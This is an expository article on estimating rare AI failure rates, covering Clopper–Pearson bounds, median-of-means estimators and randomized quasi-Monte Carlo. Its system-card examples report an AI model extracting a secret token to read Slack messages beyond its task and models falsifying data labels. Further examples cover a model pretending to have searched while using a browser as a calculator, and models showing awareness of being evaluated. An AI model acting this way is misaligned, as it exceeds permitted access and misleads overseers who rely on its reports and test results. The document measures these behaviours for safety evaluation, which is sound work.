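# Median-of-means guarantees, randomized quasi-Monte Carlo, and confidence in estimates of rare AI failure rates

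## Failure rates as averages, and three meanings of tail risk

Developers and outside evaluators test an AI model by running it many times and counting how often it does something it should not, such as leaking a password or deleting files without being asked. They estimate the model's failure rate by dividing this count by the number of runs. This works well when failures are common, but if they are rare, an evaluation of ordinary size may contain only two or three, or none, and someone still has to decide whether to release the model.

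Two tools from statistics and numerical analysis might help estimate rare failure rates. Median-of-means splits the data into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of those averages, which gives a strong guarantee against large errors. Randomized quasi-Monte Carlo draws test points that are individually random but evenly spread as a group. Since 2021, mathematicians have shown that taking the median of the estimates from several such samples can give very fast convergence. Both guarantees concern averages of functions. A failure rate is also the average of a function, though an unusual one, and how far the guarantees apply depends on the form of that function and on what kind of statement an evaluator needs to make about the failure rate.

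### The failure rate as an average

To define a failure rate, an evaluator must specify the distribution that runs come from (which prompts, how often, and with what randomness in the model's sampling) and a criterion that classifies every run as a failure or not. The indicator function f equals 1 when a run fails and 0 when it does not. The failure rate, p, is the average of f over the specified distribution, which is the probability that a run fails.

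The same construction works for physical systems. In *Recursive Estimation of a Failure Probability for a Lipschitz Function*, Bernard, Cohen and colleagues (2022) consider a computationally demanding simulation g with a random input X. They count a failure whenever g(X) exceeds a threshold T, and write the failure probability as the integral of the indicator of that event. The indicator jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of the failure region, so the integrand is not smooth even when g is.

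Plain Monte Carlo estimates p by drawing N independent runs, counting the failures K, and reporting K/N. On average this gives exactly p. Because f is always 0 or 1, f² equals f, so the variance of a single run is p − p², or p(1 − p). Averaging N independent runs divides the variance by N, so the standard error, or typical error, is √(p(1 − p)/N). Owen (2025), in *Error estimation for quasi-Monte Carlo*, points out that this square-root rate requires no smoothness and is the same in any dimension, which is convenient when the input is a language model prompt.

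For a rare failure, the error relative to p matters more than the absolute error. Dividing the standard error by p gives √((1 − p)/(Np)), which for small p is about 1/√(Np), where Np is the expected number of failures. An evaluator who wants a standard error of 10% of p therefore needs about 100 failures. Collecting them takes about a million runs if p is 1 in 10,000, and 100 billion if p is 1 in a billion. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, study probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion and treat plain random sampling as infeasible in that range, even for their small models.

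An evaluation of N = 25,000 runs on a model whose true failure rate is p = 1 in 10,000 would produce 2.5 failures on average. The standard error of the estimated rate is 0.63 in 10,000, or 63% of p. About one time in twelve, the evaluation would find no failures. Bernard and colleagues remark that the usual bell-curve approximation is of no practical interest unless the number of runs is of order 1/p, and that with far fewer runs the estimate is nearly always zero. Here N is two and a half times 1/p, so the approximation is barely useful.

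### Estimates, error bounds and confidence intervals

If the evaluator sees two failures, the point estimate is 0.8 in 10,000, with no indication of how far off it may be.

An error bound is a theorem of the form "with probability at least 95%, the error is at most C/√N", where C depends on properties of f. Mathematicians use such bounds to compare methods, since the power of N shows how quickly the error shrinks. But an evaluator who doesn't know C can't use the bound to calculate how large the error of a particular estimate might be. Owen writes, "Existence of a finite error bound does not meaningfully quantify uncertainty." A confidence interval, by contrast, is a range that the evaluator can compute from the data and anything known beforehand, and that contains the true value with at least the stated probability.

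Chebyshev's inequality shows how far apart the two can be. If σ is the standard deviation of a single run, the probability that the estimate misses by λσ/√N or more is at most 1/λ², and for 95% confidence λ is about 4.47. In the running example σ is almost exactly 0.01, so the error is at most 2.8 in 10,000 with 95% probability. This bound is correct, but the evaluator cannot calculate it, because σ is √(p(1 − p)) and p is unknown. The evaluator does know that σ cannot exceed 1/2 for any function with values between 0 and 1. Using 1/2 gives an honest confidence interval of plus or minus 141 in 10,000, which is fifty times wider and useless for a rate near 1 in 10,000.

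Evaluators commonly estimate σ from the same data and rely on the central limit theorem, which gives an interval of K/N plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard errors. This is fine with hundreds of failures. With none, the estimated σ is zero and the interval shrinks to the single point zero, so evaluators report complete certainty that there are no failures when they have the least information about them.

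### The exact binomial bound

For an indicator, we can do better than any of the above, because the number of failures in N independent runs follows a binomial distribution whose only unknown is p. Parulekar and Liu note that an estimate that is too low can miss a real failure mode, while one that is too high creates false alarms or misdirects auditing effort. A safety evaluator will therefore usually want a one-sided statement first, in the form of an upper bound on p.

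Having seen K failures, the evaluator looks for the rate p_U that solves

Pr[Binomial(N, p_U) ≤ K] = δ.

If the true failure rate were above p_U, a count of K or lower would have probability below δ, so the evaluator rules out those rates. Statisticians call p_U the Clopper–Pearson upper bound, and its guarantee is exact for every N. The bound fails only when K is so low that p_U is below the true p, which by construction happens with probability at most δ.

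With no failures, the equation reduces to (1 − p_U)^N = δ, so p_U = 1 − δ^(1/N). This is never more than ln(1/δ)/N and is very close to it when N is large. At 95% confidence, δ = 0.05 and ln(1/δ) = ln(20) ≈ 2.996. This gives the "rule of three", which says that the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/N after N runs without a failure.

These are the possible outcomes of the running example:

| Failures seen | Chance of this outcome | Estimate (per 10,000) | 95% upper bound (per 10,000) |
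|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.2% | 0 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 20.5% | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 25.7% | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 21.4% | 1.2 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 13.4% | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| 5 or more | 10.9% | 2.0 or more | 4.2 or more |

Every bound in the last column is above the true rate of 1, so at this p the bound always holds, although the method guarantees only 95% coverage. Coverage exceeds 95% because failure counts are whole numbers and the method is conservative. With 25,000 runs, the bound can't fall below 1.2 in 10,000, even if there are no failures. Showing that a rate is at most 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs, and a model whose true rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 has only a 5% chance of completing that many without a failure. Raising the confidence level takes fewer extra runs than lowering the bound tenfold. Going from 95% to 99.9% confidence raises the zero-failure bound from 1.2 to 2.8 in 10,000, whereas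 a bound ten times lower always requires ten times as many clean runs.

The same equation also works for an imperfect auditor. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked how common a new kind of misbehaviour could be in real ChatGPT traffic without their audit finding it. They assumed that the audit catches anything that occurs at least ten times in the sample. They also allowed for up to ten new kinds, which left each one a 0.5% chance of being missed. With about 700,000 conversations, this gives a threshold of 2.86 in 100,000, or 20 expected occurrences. For an auditor who could spot a single occurrence and was looking for only one kind, the rule of three would give 0.43 in 100,000.

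All these figures assume independent runs. If ten samples from one prompt tend to fail together, they carry less information than ten independent runs, and the computed bound may be too low.

### A reported failure rate

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, gives a real failure rate with its sample size. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, had Astra redo the last turn of each with simulated tools, and ran an automated monitor that graded misaligned behaviour in the results from 0 to 4. The monitor flagged 34 tasks at severity 3 or higher, a rate of 0.063%. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, received 73 such flags on the same tasks, or 0.135%. Severity 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to. In one case, the user wanted Astra to investigate duplicate notifications,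 and Astra extracted a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

If we treat the tasks as independent runs, 34 failures give a relative error of about 17% and a 95% upper bound of 0.083%. We would then expect about 630 flags in a million tasks of the same kind, or 830 if the true rate equals the upper bound. Astra had no flags of severity 4, the grade for actions that belong to a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, zero such flags in 54,218 tasks gives a 95% upper bound of about 55 per million tasks.

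Small failure rates matter because a widely used model handles so many requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a model that gives safe responses throughout a small beta test but reveals dangerous information when it processes billions of requests. At the running example's rate of 1 in 10,000, a billion requests would contain about 100,000 failures.

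The card also illustrates how little the number of runs by itself matters for relative error. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave the models a simulated research task and found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, against 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The relative error is about 24% for Astra and 13% for Sol, which had a hundredth of the runs but about twice as many failures. In 20,000 control runs, where the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified nothing, so the upper bound on its falsification rate there is 1.5 in 10,000.

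Apollo did not regard its low rates as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. Its testing time was short, and Astra's outputs expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41% of samples at one reasoning setting and 51% at a higher one. A binomial bound accounts only for sampling error under the distribution that the evaluator sampled. If the model behaves differently in use, the bound does not apply to its failure rate there. OpenAI likewise presents its 0.063% as a signal about internal deployment, not as a direct measure of safety outside the company.

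Williams and colleagues forecast that GPT-5.4 would engage in "calculator hacking", using a browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, 1.7 times per 100,000 responses. After release, they measured 35.2 per 100,000. They list roughly 200,000 conversations for the earlier traffic they replayed, and with a sample of that size, the 95% upper bound for such a forecast is under 5 per 100,000. Sampling error cannot plausibly explain a 21-fold difference, and they attribute most of the forecast error to differences between the test environment and the real one.

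### Three things called tail risk

Statisticians usually use "tail risk" to mean the risk that the estimate, K/N, is far from p. In the running example, there is an 8% chance that the evaluator reports zero and an 11% chance that the estimate is at least double the true rate. A median-of-means theorem applies directly only to this kind of risk. It limits how often an estimate differs from the average by more than a given amount, but it doesn't change the average or add failures to the data.

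People who work on AI safety more often mean that the behaviour itself is rare. Williams and colleagues use "tail risks" in this sense when they warn that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million; the chance is just under 10%. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the same work, gives 1 in 200,000 messages as the lowest rate the method can measure in practice. At such rates, an estimate can have a small absolute error and still be useless. If the true rate were 1 in 10 million, an evaluator who always reported zero would miss every catastrophe but be off by only 1 in 10 million, an error few estimators could beat.

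Tail risk can also mean severity, or how bad a failure is when it happens. An indicator discards this information. Suppose two systems both fail once in 10,000 runs. Every failure of the first costs $1,000. The second is the same except that one failure in a thousand costs $1 billion. The average loss per run is 10 cents for the first system and about $100 for the second, but p and every bound on it are the same for both. Recording the cost of each failure would hardly help an evaluator with 25,000 runs, because the chance that they include even one billion-dollar failure is about 1 in 400.

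## What the median-of-means theorem guarantees

The billion-dollar failures make the second system's costs heavy-tailed, meaning that rare, enormous values strongly influence the average. Median-of-means is meant for such data, because a plain average can be badly wrong much more often than a bell curve would predict.

### Large errors of the sample mean

Suppose each run yields a number with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and we know only that σ is finite. By Chebyshev's inequality, the average of N independent runs is within σ/√(Nδ) of μ with probability at least 1 − δ. Because of the factor 1/√δ, reducing δ from 5% to one in a million multiplies this error bound by 224, whereas for Gaussian data the bound would need to grow only by a factor of 2.5.

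*Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance* (Catoni, 2010) constructs distributions for which Chebyshev's inequality is nearly exact, so a better proof could not tighten the bound much. In one example, a run yields 0 except once in 100,000 times, when it yields +316 or −316 with equal probability. The mean is 0, σ is 1, and the average of 1,000 runs has a standard error of 0.032. In about 99% of samples, every value is 0 and the average is exactly right. In just under 1%, there is one extreme value, which moves the average by 0.316, or ten standard errors. Chebyshev's inequality allows an error of that size 1% of the time. With Gaussian data, the probability would be about 10⁻²³.

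This example is tuned to a sample of 1,000. If the distribution stays fixed and N grows, the average eventually behaves like a Gaussian variable, but an evaluator with a fixed budget can't tell whether N is large enough for that. The weakness also appears in less contrived cases. Catoni simulated mixtures of two or three Gaussian distributions, with samples of 100 to 2,000, and found that a better estimator could shorten a 90% interval by more than a quarter.

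A sub-Gaussian guarantee replaces the factor 1/√δ with √(ln(1/δ)), which grows much more slowly as δ shrinks. For every distribution with finite variance, it limits the error to a constant times σ√(ln(1/δ)/N) with probability at least 1 − δ. Median-of-means has this guarantee, unlike the sample mean.

### The algorithm and its proof

Median-of-means splits N runs into k blocks of m runs each and reports the median of the k block averages. Several groups arrived at the method separately, before it had that name. Devroye, Lerasle and colleagues (2015), in *Sub-Gaussian mean estimators*, trace it to work by Nemirovsky and Yudin (1983) on stochastic optimisation, Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani (1986) on sampling from large discrete structures, and Alon, Matias and Szegedy (1996) on algorithms that summarise large data sets. *Solving Stochastic Fixed-Point Equations with High Probability* (2026)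 describes the method as a form of boosting, because it turns an estimator that is right most of the time into one that is almost always right.

*Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) gives the full proof, which is short. The average of m runs has standard deviation σ/√m, so by Chebyshev's inequality each block average lies within 2σ/√m of μ with probability at least 3/4. We call a block bad if its average is farther from μ than that.

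If the median is more than 2σ/√m from μ, at least half of the block averages are also more than 2σ/√m from μ, on the same side, so at least half of the blocks are bad. A single block can't cause this, however extreme its average, because the median depends on how many averages lie on each side of it, not on how far away they are.

It remains to limit the chance that half the blocks are bad. Blocks are independent and each is bad with probability at most 1/4, so the expected number of bad blocks is at most k/4, and half would be at least k/4 more than expected. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent bounded variables strays from its expected value, gives this a probability of at most exp(−2(k/4)²/k), which is exp(−k/8). So

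Pr[|median − μ| > 2σ/√m] ≤ exp(−k/8).

For a risk of at most δ, we need k = 8 ln(1/δ) blocks. Since m = N/k, the radius 2σ/√m is the same as σ√(4k/N), and putting in the value of k gives

σ√(32 ln(1/δ)/N),

apart from a small increase when we round k up to a whole number.

### What more blocks buy

With ten blocks, this bound gives δ of about 0.29, which is a very weak guarantee. The table lists the number of blocks needed for smaller values of δ and the resulting radius in units of σ/√N, the standard error of the sample mean. The last two columns are for the sample mean.

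| Risk δ | Blocks | Median-of-means radius | Chebyshev radius | Radius for Gaussian data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24 | 9.8 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 37 | 12.1 | 10 | 2.6 |
| 0.1% | 56 | 14.9 | 32 | 3.3 |
| 1 in a million | 111 | 21.0 | 1,000 | 4.9 |

At 95% confidence, the level evaluators use most, the median-of-means radius is more than twice the radius that Chebyshev's inequality gives for the ordinary average. The median-of-means radius is smaller only when δ is below about 1 in 160. Median-of-means therefore helps mainly at very high confidence, for instance when someone estimates thousands of quantities at once and wants all of the estimates to be good.

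Some of the disadvantage at 95% comes from the proof. If each of ten blocks is bad with probability 1/4, the exact binomial chance that five or more are bad is 7.8%, well below Hoeffding's 29%. Devroye and colleagues avoid Hoeffding's inequality with a sharper lemma. Let s be the standard deviation of one block average. For any L above 1,

Pr[|median − μ| > 2Ls] ≤ L^(−k).

By Chebyshev's inequality, a block average misses μ by more than 2Ls with probability at most 1/(4L²). The median can miss by that much only if at least k/2 of the blocks do. There are at most 2^k ways to choose which blocks miss, so the probability that the median misses is at most 2^k × (1/(4L²))^(k/2), which equals L^(−k). With ten blocks and L = 2, the median is within four block standard deviations of μ except with probability at most 1/1,024. Choosing L to minimize the radius (L = √e, with 2 ln(1/δ) blocks) reduces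 the constant from 32 to about 21.7.

Other papers have lowered the constant by changing how reliable each block has to be. *Certifying localizable quantum properties with constant sample complexity* (2025) uses longer blocks that miss with probability at most 1/6, and obtains a constant of 27. *Nonasymptotic bounds on the mean square error for MCMC estimates* (2011) uses a nearly optimal miss probability of about 0.12, and obtains about 19.3. All these constants are worst-case bounds. *U-statistics of growing order and sub-Gaussian mean estimators with sharp constants* (2022) considers large samples in which the number of blocks grows slowly enough. The constant that matches the estimator's actual behaviour is then π, compared with 2 for the sample mean of Gaussian data, so even in this favourable setting the median-of-means radius is about 25% larger.

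### What the theorem assumes

The proof requires that the blocks are independent, their averages have the same mean μ, and the variance is finite. The values don't have to be bounded, and the blocks don't have to be identically distributed.

It also doesn't need the runs within a block to be independent. We used independence there only to calculate the block's standard deviation as σ/√m. If the runs depend on one another, the sharper lemma still holds with the actual value of s, which may be much larger or much smaller than σ/√m. For example, *Nonasymptotic bounds on the mean square error for MCMC estimates* takes the median over independent copies of a Markov chain, a process in which each draw depends on the one before. *Optimal confidence for Monte Carlo integration of smooth functions* (2018) states the result for any Monte Carlo algorithm with a known limit on its chance of a large error.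 A replicate of randomized quasi-Monte Carlo can therefore serve as a block, even though its points are dependent by design.

The guarantee requires the blocks to be independent. If every block reuses the same prompts, and those prompts are unusually easy, all the block averages are too low and so is their median. The guarantee also assumes that the blocks have the same mean, although the median can tolerate a minority of biased blocks with some loss of accuracy.

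The √N rate depends on finite variance. Median-of-means still works when only a lower moment is finite, but the error shrinks more slowly. If the average of |X − μ|^1.5 is finite but the variance isn't, the error falls like N^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many runs. Devroye and colleagues proved that no estimator can improve on this rate.

The median of the block averages estimates the median of their distribution, which differs from μ when that distribution is lopsided. The difference is at most one standard deviation of a block average, so the theorem's radius covers it, but adding more blocks of the same length does not remove it.

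### One confidence level at a time

Because k depends on δ, an evaluator who wants 95% confidence and one who wants 99.9% will split the same data differently and generally report different estimates. A single estimate with sub-Gaussian error at every confidence level would be more convenient, but Lugosi and Mendelson prove that no estimator can provide one if we assume only finite variance.

Their argument uses counts of rare events. Suppose the expected total count in the whole sample is either 1 or some much larger number c, and the observed total is c. Given that total, the distribution of events over the runs is the same in both cases, so how the events are spread doesn't help distinguish the cases. When the expected total is c, a total of c is typical, so an estimator with a good guarantee at moderate δ must return a value near c/N at least half the time on such data. It must then do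 the same when the expected total is 1 and c events occur by chance. This is extremely rare, but for large c it is still more likely than a sub-Gaussian guarantee at very small δ allows for an error of that size. An estimator that takes δ as an input can avoid the conflict because it can treat the same data as typical at one δ and as very unlikely at another.

Extra knowledge about the distribution also helps. Devroye and colleagues constructed estimators that work for a wide range of δ when the variance is known to within a constant factor. Lugosi and Mendelson showed that if the third moment is finite, median-of-means itself can use a single k, of order √N, for every δ down to about exp(−c√N), for some constant c. Without such knowledge, the evaluator should fix δ and k before seeing the results, because an evaluator who chooses them afterward could try several values of k and report the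 most convenient median.

There is also a limit on how small δ can be, because k can't exceed the number of runs, N. When δ is far below e^(−N), no estimator remains sub-Gaussian, and Degenne and Mathieu (2024) found in *Information Lower Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation* that the best achievable error grows exponentially with ln(1/δ)/N. With thousands of runs, such a δ is too small to matter in practice.

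The unknown σ is a bigger practical problem. The radius depends on σ, as in Chebyshev's inequality, even though the algorithm doesn't use it. Catoni states that if we know only that the variance is finite, we can't compute a confidence interval from the data. We would need an upper bound on σ or on the kurtosis (the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by σ⁴), which limits how far off an estimate of σ can be.

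### Later estimators with better constants

Catoni's estimator reduces the influence of extreme values without splitting the data. The sample mean is the number y for which the deviations X − y add up to zero. Catoni's estimator is the y for which they add up to zero after each is passed through a function that grows only logarithmically for large values. This lowers the constant from 32 to almost 2, and no estimator can get below 2 because that is the best possible constant for Gaussian data. However, tuning the function requires knowing σ or an upper bound on it.

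Lee and Valiant (2020) removed this requirement in *Optimal Sub-Gaussian Mean Estimation in ℝ*. Their estimator starts from a median-of-means guess, then discards a fraction of each data point in proportion to its squared distance from the guess, so that the discarded fractions add up to ⅓ ln(1/δ) points. The error is at most σ√(2 ln(1/δ)/N), times a factor that approaches 1 as δ and ln(1/δ)/N approach zero. In that limit, this bound is a quarter of the radius we derived for median-of-means. *All-Purpose Mean Estimation over R* extends the analysis of this estimator to data with outliers and to distributions with fewer finite moments.

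Lee and Valiant explain the quantity ⅓ ln(1/δ) using the example of a rare 0–1 variable. The number of events is then approximately Poisson, with a longer tail above its mean than below, and subtracting ⅓ ln(1/δ) from the count balances the risk of large errors on the two sides. At 95% confidence the correction is almost exactly 1, so an evaluator who saw two failures would report one. This makes sense if overestimates and underestimates are equally harmful, but it moves the estimate in the wrong direction for a safety evaluator who wants an upper bound on the failure rate.

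The trimmed mean is a simpler estimator that drops an equal number of the largest and smallest values and averages the rest. In *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean*, Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico (2025) proved that it is sub-Gaussian whenever the variance is finite. With the explicit constants in their most general theorem, however, the radius at 95% confidence is about 41σ/√N, four times that of median-of-means. A theorem that also assumes a finite moment above the second reduces this to about 4σ/√N, but if that moment is the fourth, its conditions require nearly a trillion runs. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that bounds of this kind are often pessimistic, so the estimator may well do better in practice. Trimming is also a problem when failures are rare, because at 95% confidence the general theorem drops five values from each end, which would delete every failure from a sample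 with five or fewer.

### Why 0–1 data are different

A failure indicator is always 0 or 1, so it can't take the enormous values that make these estimators worthwhile. Because it is bounded, Hoeffding's inequality applies directly to the N runs. With probability at least 1 − δ, K/N is within √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)) of p, a radius that depends only on N and δ. For 25,000 runs and 95% confidence, the radius is 86 in 10,000, compared with 141 in 10,000 from Chebyshev's inequality with σ = 1/2. This is still much too wide, because Hoeffding's inequality doesn't account for how small the variance is.

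Devroye and colleagues use Bennett's inequality, which takes account of the variance, to study variables that always stay within ησ of their mean for a fixed η. They find that the sample mean then has a nearly optimal sub-Gaussian guarantee as long as ln(1/δ) is at most a small multiple of N/η². For a rare failure, η is about 1/√p, so N/η² is about Np, the expected number of failures. The range of confidence levels at which the sample mean is sub-Gaussian therefore depends on that number, and the range is narrow when only two or three failures are expected.

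Beyond that range, the probability of a large error still falls very quickly. In Catoni's example, the sample mean was ten standard errors off almost 1% of the time. In the evaluation with 2.5 expected failures, an error of that size would require at least 19 failures, which has a binomial probability of about 3 in 100 billion.

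## Randomized quasi-Monte Carlo and why the median helps it

The median helps little when counting independent failures, but it can greatly improve randomized quasi-Monte Carlo (RQMC). For smooth functions, most RQMC estimates are extremely accurate, but a few are much worse. This heavy tail of errors comes from the random placement of the points, so it appears even when the function is bounded.

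RQMC works on functions of numbers between 0 and 1. If a run needs s random inputs, each uniform between 0 and 1, its outcome is f(x) for a point x in the s-dimensional unit cube, and the average outcome μ is the integral of f over the cube. (In this literature s is the number of inputs, not a standard deviation.)

### Evenly spread points

Suppose we draw eight independent random numbers between 0 and 1. The chance that every eighth of the interval gets exactly one is 0.24%, so there are almost always gaps and clumps. We could instead put one random point in each eighth. When we estimate the average of f(x) = x, the standard error is 0.102 with eight independent points. With one point per eighth it is 0.013, because each point can vary only within its own eighth. With n points, using one per equal subinterval reduces this standard error from 1/√(12n) to 1/√(12n³).

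As the number of inputs grows, putting one point in every grid cell soon takes too many points. A grid with ten cells along each of six axes has a million cells. Digital nets are sets of n = 2^d points that are even in a weaker sense. The best net of 16 points in a unit square has exactly one point in every rectangle of area 1/16 that we can make by repeatedly halving the sides, whether we cut the square into 16 columns, 16 rows, or a 4 by 4, 8 by 2, or 2 by 8 grid. In higher dimensions such perfect nets may not exist. A general net has a quality parameter t and guarantees exactly 2^t points in every such box of volume 2^t/n. For the widely used Sobol' nets, t grows at a rate of s log s, where s is the number of inputs, so the guarantee covers only larger boxes as s rises.

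Quasi-Monte Carlo estimates an integral using a fixed set of n evenly spread points. Its error shrinks almost as fast as 1/n if the function has finite Hardy–Krause variation, which measures how much the function goes up and down, including through interactions between inputs. But because the points are fixed, the method gives a single estimate and no indication of how far off it is.

### Scrambling and replicates

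RQMC randomizes the points of a net in a way that ensures they still form a net. *Super-polynomial accuracy of one dimensional randomized nets using the median-of-means* (Pan and Owen, 2022) studies the random linear scramble with a digital shift, which Matoušek introduced in 1998.

In binary, the eight points 0, 1/8, 2/8, ..., 7/8 are 0.000, 0.001, 0.010, ..., 0.111. The scramble gives each point a new, longer string of binary digits. Each new digit is the sum of some of the point's three original digits, recorded as 0 if the sum is even and 1 if it is odd. A random matrix of zeros and ones, the same for all eight points, has one row for each new digit, and the row determines which original digits go into the sum. Row 1 uses only the first digit. Row 2 uses the second digit and, depending on a coin flip, the first. Row 3 uses the third digit, and a separate coin flip for each of the other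 two determines whether it is included. From row 4 onwards, all three digits are included or left out by separate coin flips. The digital shift then uses one more coin flip for each digit position and, on heads, swaps 0 and 1 in that position for all eight points.

The first three digits of the new points still run through all eight combinations, so every eighth still contains one point. The later digits determine that point's position within the eighth. The shift makes each point uniformly random on its own, so the average of f over the points is an unbiased estimate of μ. But the points depend on one another because they share the same coin flips. A fresh set of flips gives an independent replicate. With s inputs, each coordinate has its own matrix and shift.

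For a smooth function, the root mean squared error of a replicate shrinks almost as fast as n^(−3/2), so using 16 times as many points cuts the error by a factor of nearly 64, compared with nearly 16 for an unrandomized net and 4 for plain Monte Carlo. Users normally average their replicates, which divides the error by the square root of the number of replicates.

### One unlucky row

The n^(−3/2) rate does not improve when the function is smoother, and Pan and Owen explain why with a one-dimensional example. With n = 2^d points, digit d + 1 decides whether a point lies in the left or right half of its interval of length 1/n. If row d + 1 of the matrix contains at least one 1, exactly half of the points land in left halves and half in right halves. But the entries of that row are d coin flips, so they are all zero with probability 2^(−d), or 1/n. The digit then depends only on the shift,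 which is the same for every point, so all n points land in the left halves of their intervals or all land in the right halves.

For f(x) = x, this makes the estimate too low or too high by 1/(4n). For other smooth functions, the error is about 1/(4n) times the average slope. (The paper gives 1/8 instead of 1/4, but the case f(x) = x shows that this is a mistake.) An error of order 1/n that occurs with probability 1/n adds a term of order n^(−3) to the variance, and the square root of that term is of order n^(−3/2).

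We can work out the whole error distribution for f(x) = x. The variance of a replicate is 1/(12n³), and the cases where row d + 1 is zero account for 1/(16n³), or three quarters of it. With n = 1,024, the standard deviation of a replicate is 8.8 in a million, far larger than a typical error. Row 11 is zero in one of every 1,024 replicates on average, and the error is then 244 in a million, or 28 standard deviations. If row 12 is zero instead, the error is half as large, if row 13 is zero, a quarter as large, and so on. If the computer keeps 64 binary digits, about 95% of replicates have no zero row, and their error is below 3 × 10⁻²⁰.

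If we compute 11 replicates, there is a 44% chance that at least one has a zero row, which moves the average away from 1/2. The median is affected only if at least six of the 11 have one, which happens less than once in 100,000 attempts.

We could also redesign the scramble so that row d + 1 is never zero. Owen did this in 2003, and the variance for smooth functions fell to order n^(−4). It could not fall further because rows d + 1 and d + 2 are identical in that design, which causes a smaller error of the same kind. Taking the median deals with all these accidental row patterns, and we don't have to identify them first.

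### The error as a sum of Walsh terms

For a general function, the analysis uses Walsh functions, which do the job that sine waves do in Fourier analysis. A Walsh function looks at a particular set of binary digits of x and equals +1 if their sum is even and −1 if it is odd. We can write f as a sum of Walsh functions with coefficients f̂(k), where k = 0 labels the constant function and f̂(0) is μ. Pan and Owen (2022), in *Super-polynomial accuracy of multidimensional randomized nets using the median-of-means*, show that the error of a replicate is

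estimate − μ = Σ Z(k) S(k) f̂(k), summed over all k ≠ 0.

Z(k) is 0 if the kth Walsh function averages to zero over the n points, as it does over the whole cube, and 1 if it doesn't. The scrambling matrices determine Z(k), and therefore which coefficients enter the error. S(k) gives each of these coefficients a random sign. It is +1 or −1 with equal probability and depends only on the digital shift.

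In one dimension, Z(k) = 1 means that the matrix rows for the digits in k sum to zero modulo 2. The simplest case is a single zero row, then two identical rows. The sum is never zero if all the digits in k are among the first d. Otherwise, it is zero with probability exactly 1/n. With s inputs, the probability that Z(k) = 1 is at most 2^(t+s)/n.

How much damage an accident does depends on f̂(k). For very smooth functions in one dimension, f̂(k) is roughly 2^(−w), where w is the sum of the digit positions in k, so only accidents with small w matter. The number of digit sets with a given w is the number of ways to write w as a sum of distinct whole numbers, which grows roughly like exp(π√(w/3)). Pan and Owen take this count from the theory of partitions, a branch of combinatorics that had played little part in quasi-Monte Carlo. Each accident has probability 1/n, so a typical replicate avoids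 them all as long as there are fewer than n of them. Setting exp(π√(w/3)) equal to n gives w = 3(ln n)²/π², and a typical error of about

2^(−w) = n^(−0.21 ln n).

With s inputs, there are more ways to reach the same total w, because the digits can come from any coordinate. The number of ways grows like exp(π√(sw/3)), so for a given count, w is smaller by a factor of s than with one input.

### The theorem for analytic functions

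Pan and Owen turn this reasoning into a theorem with the following premises:

- f is analytic on the whole cube including its edges, which means that near every point it equals its Taylor series.
- The points come from a base-2 digital sequence, such as Sobol's, with a random linear scramble and a digital shift.
- The computer keeps infinitely many digits.

Under these conditions, the error of one replicate is less than 2^(−λd²/s + B₁ d log d) except with probability at most B₂/√d. Here d is log₂ n, λ is about 0.146, and B₁ and B₂ do not depend on n. If we ignore the smaller term, the error is n^(−c ln(n)/s) for any c below 3 ln(2)/π², or about 0.21. (With log₂ n in the exponent, the limit on c is 0.146. The paper's introduction mistakenly pairs 0.21 with log₂.) The exponent grows in magnitude with n, so the error eventually falls faster than any fixed power of n.

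The probability of a bad replicate falls slowly because many different accidents are possible. In one dimension it is below 0.4/√d for d up to 512, a bound of 13% at n = 1,024 and 9% at about a million points. That is a weak guarantee for a single replicate, but taking the median quickly improves it. If each replicate is bad with probability q, the counting argument we used for blocks bounds the probability that the median of 2r − 1 replicates is bad by (4q)^r. The number r must grow at least in proportion to d² for the root mean squared error of the median to reach the full rate. The theorem then needs only a finite number of digits, at least λd²/s.

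With more than a few inputs, the rate helps little at realistic sample sizes. It beats n^(−3/2) only when 0.146d/s exceeds 1.5, so d must be more than 10 times s. With six inputs, this means about 2⁶², or 5 × 10¹⁸, points, even ignoring the B₁ term. Pan and Owen acknowledge this and argue separately that, for smaller samples, the median should do much better than the average whenever a set of unlucky scrambles, with a total probability below 1/8, produces nearly all of the variance. They expect this when a few inputs account for most of the variation in f.

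Their experiments show the median's advantage at ordinary sample sizes. In the one-dimensional paper, they integrated x·exp(x), whose average is exactly 1, and repeated the median of 11 replicates 250 times. The average was more accurate with one, two or four points, but the median was more accurate with 16 or more. With 32-bit points, the median's error stopped falling at about 10⁻⁹, while with 64 bits it kept falling up to the largest sample, 32,768 points. They also tested a six-input formula for the voltage in an electronic circuit, and the standard deviation of the median fell faster than that of the average. They didn't know the true value there, so the comparison leaves out any bias from taking a median.

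### Functions of unknown smoothness

Most functions are not analytic, and users often don't know how smooth theirs is. Other digital nets, called higher-order nets, use additional smoothness, but the user must choose the order in advance, and the nets don't use any smoothness beyond that order.

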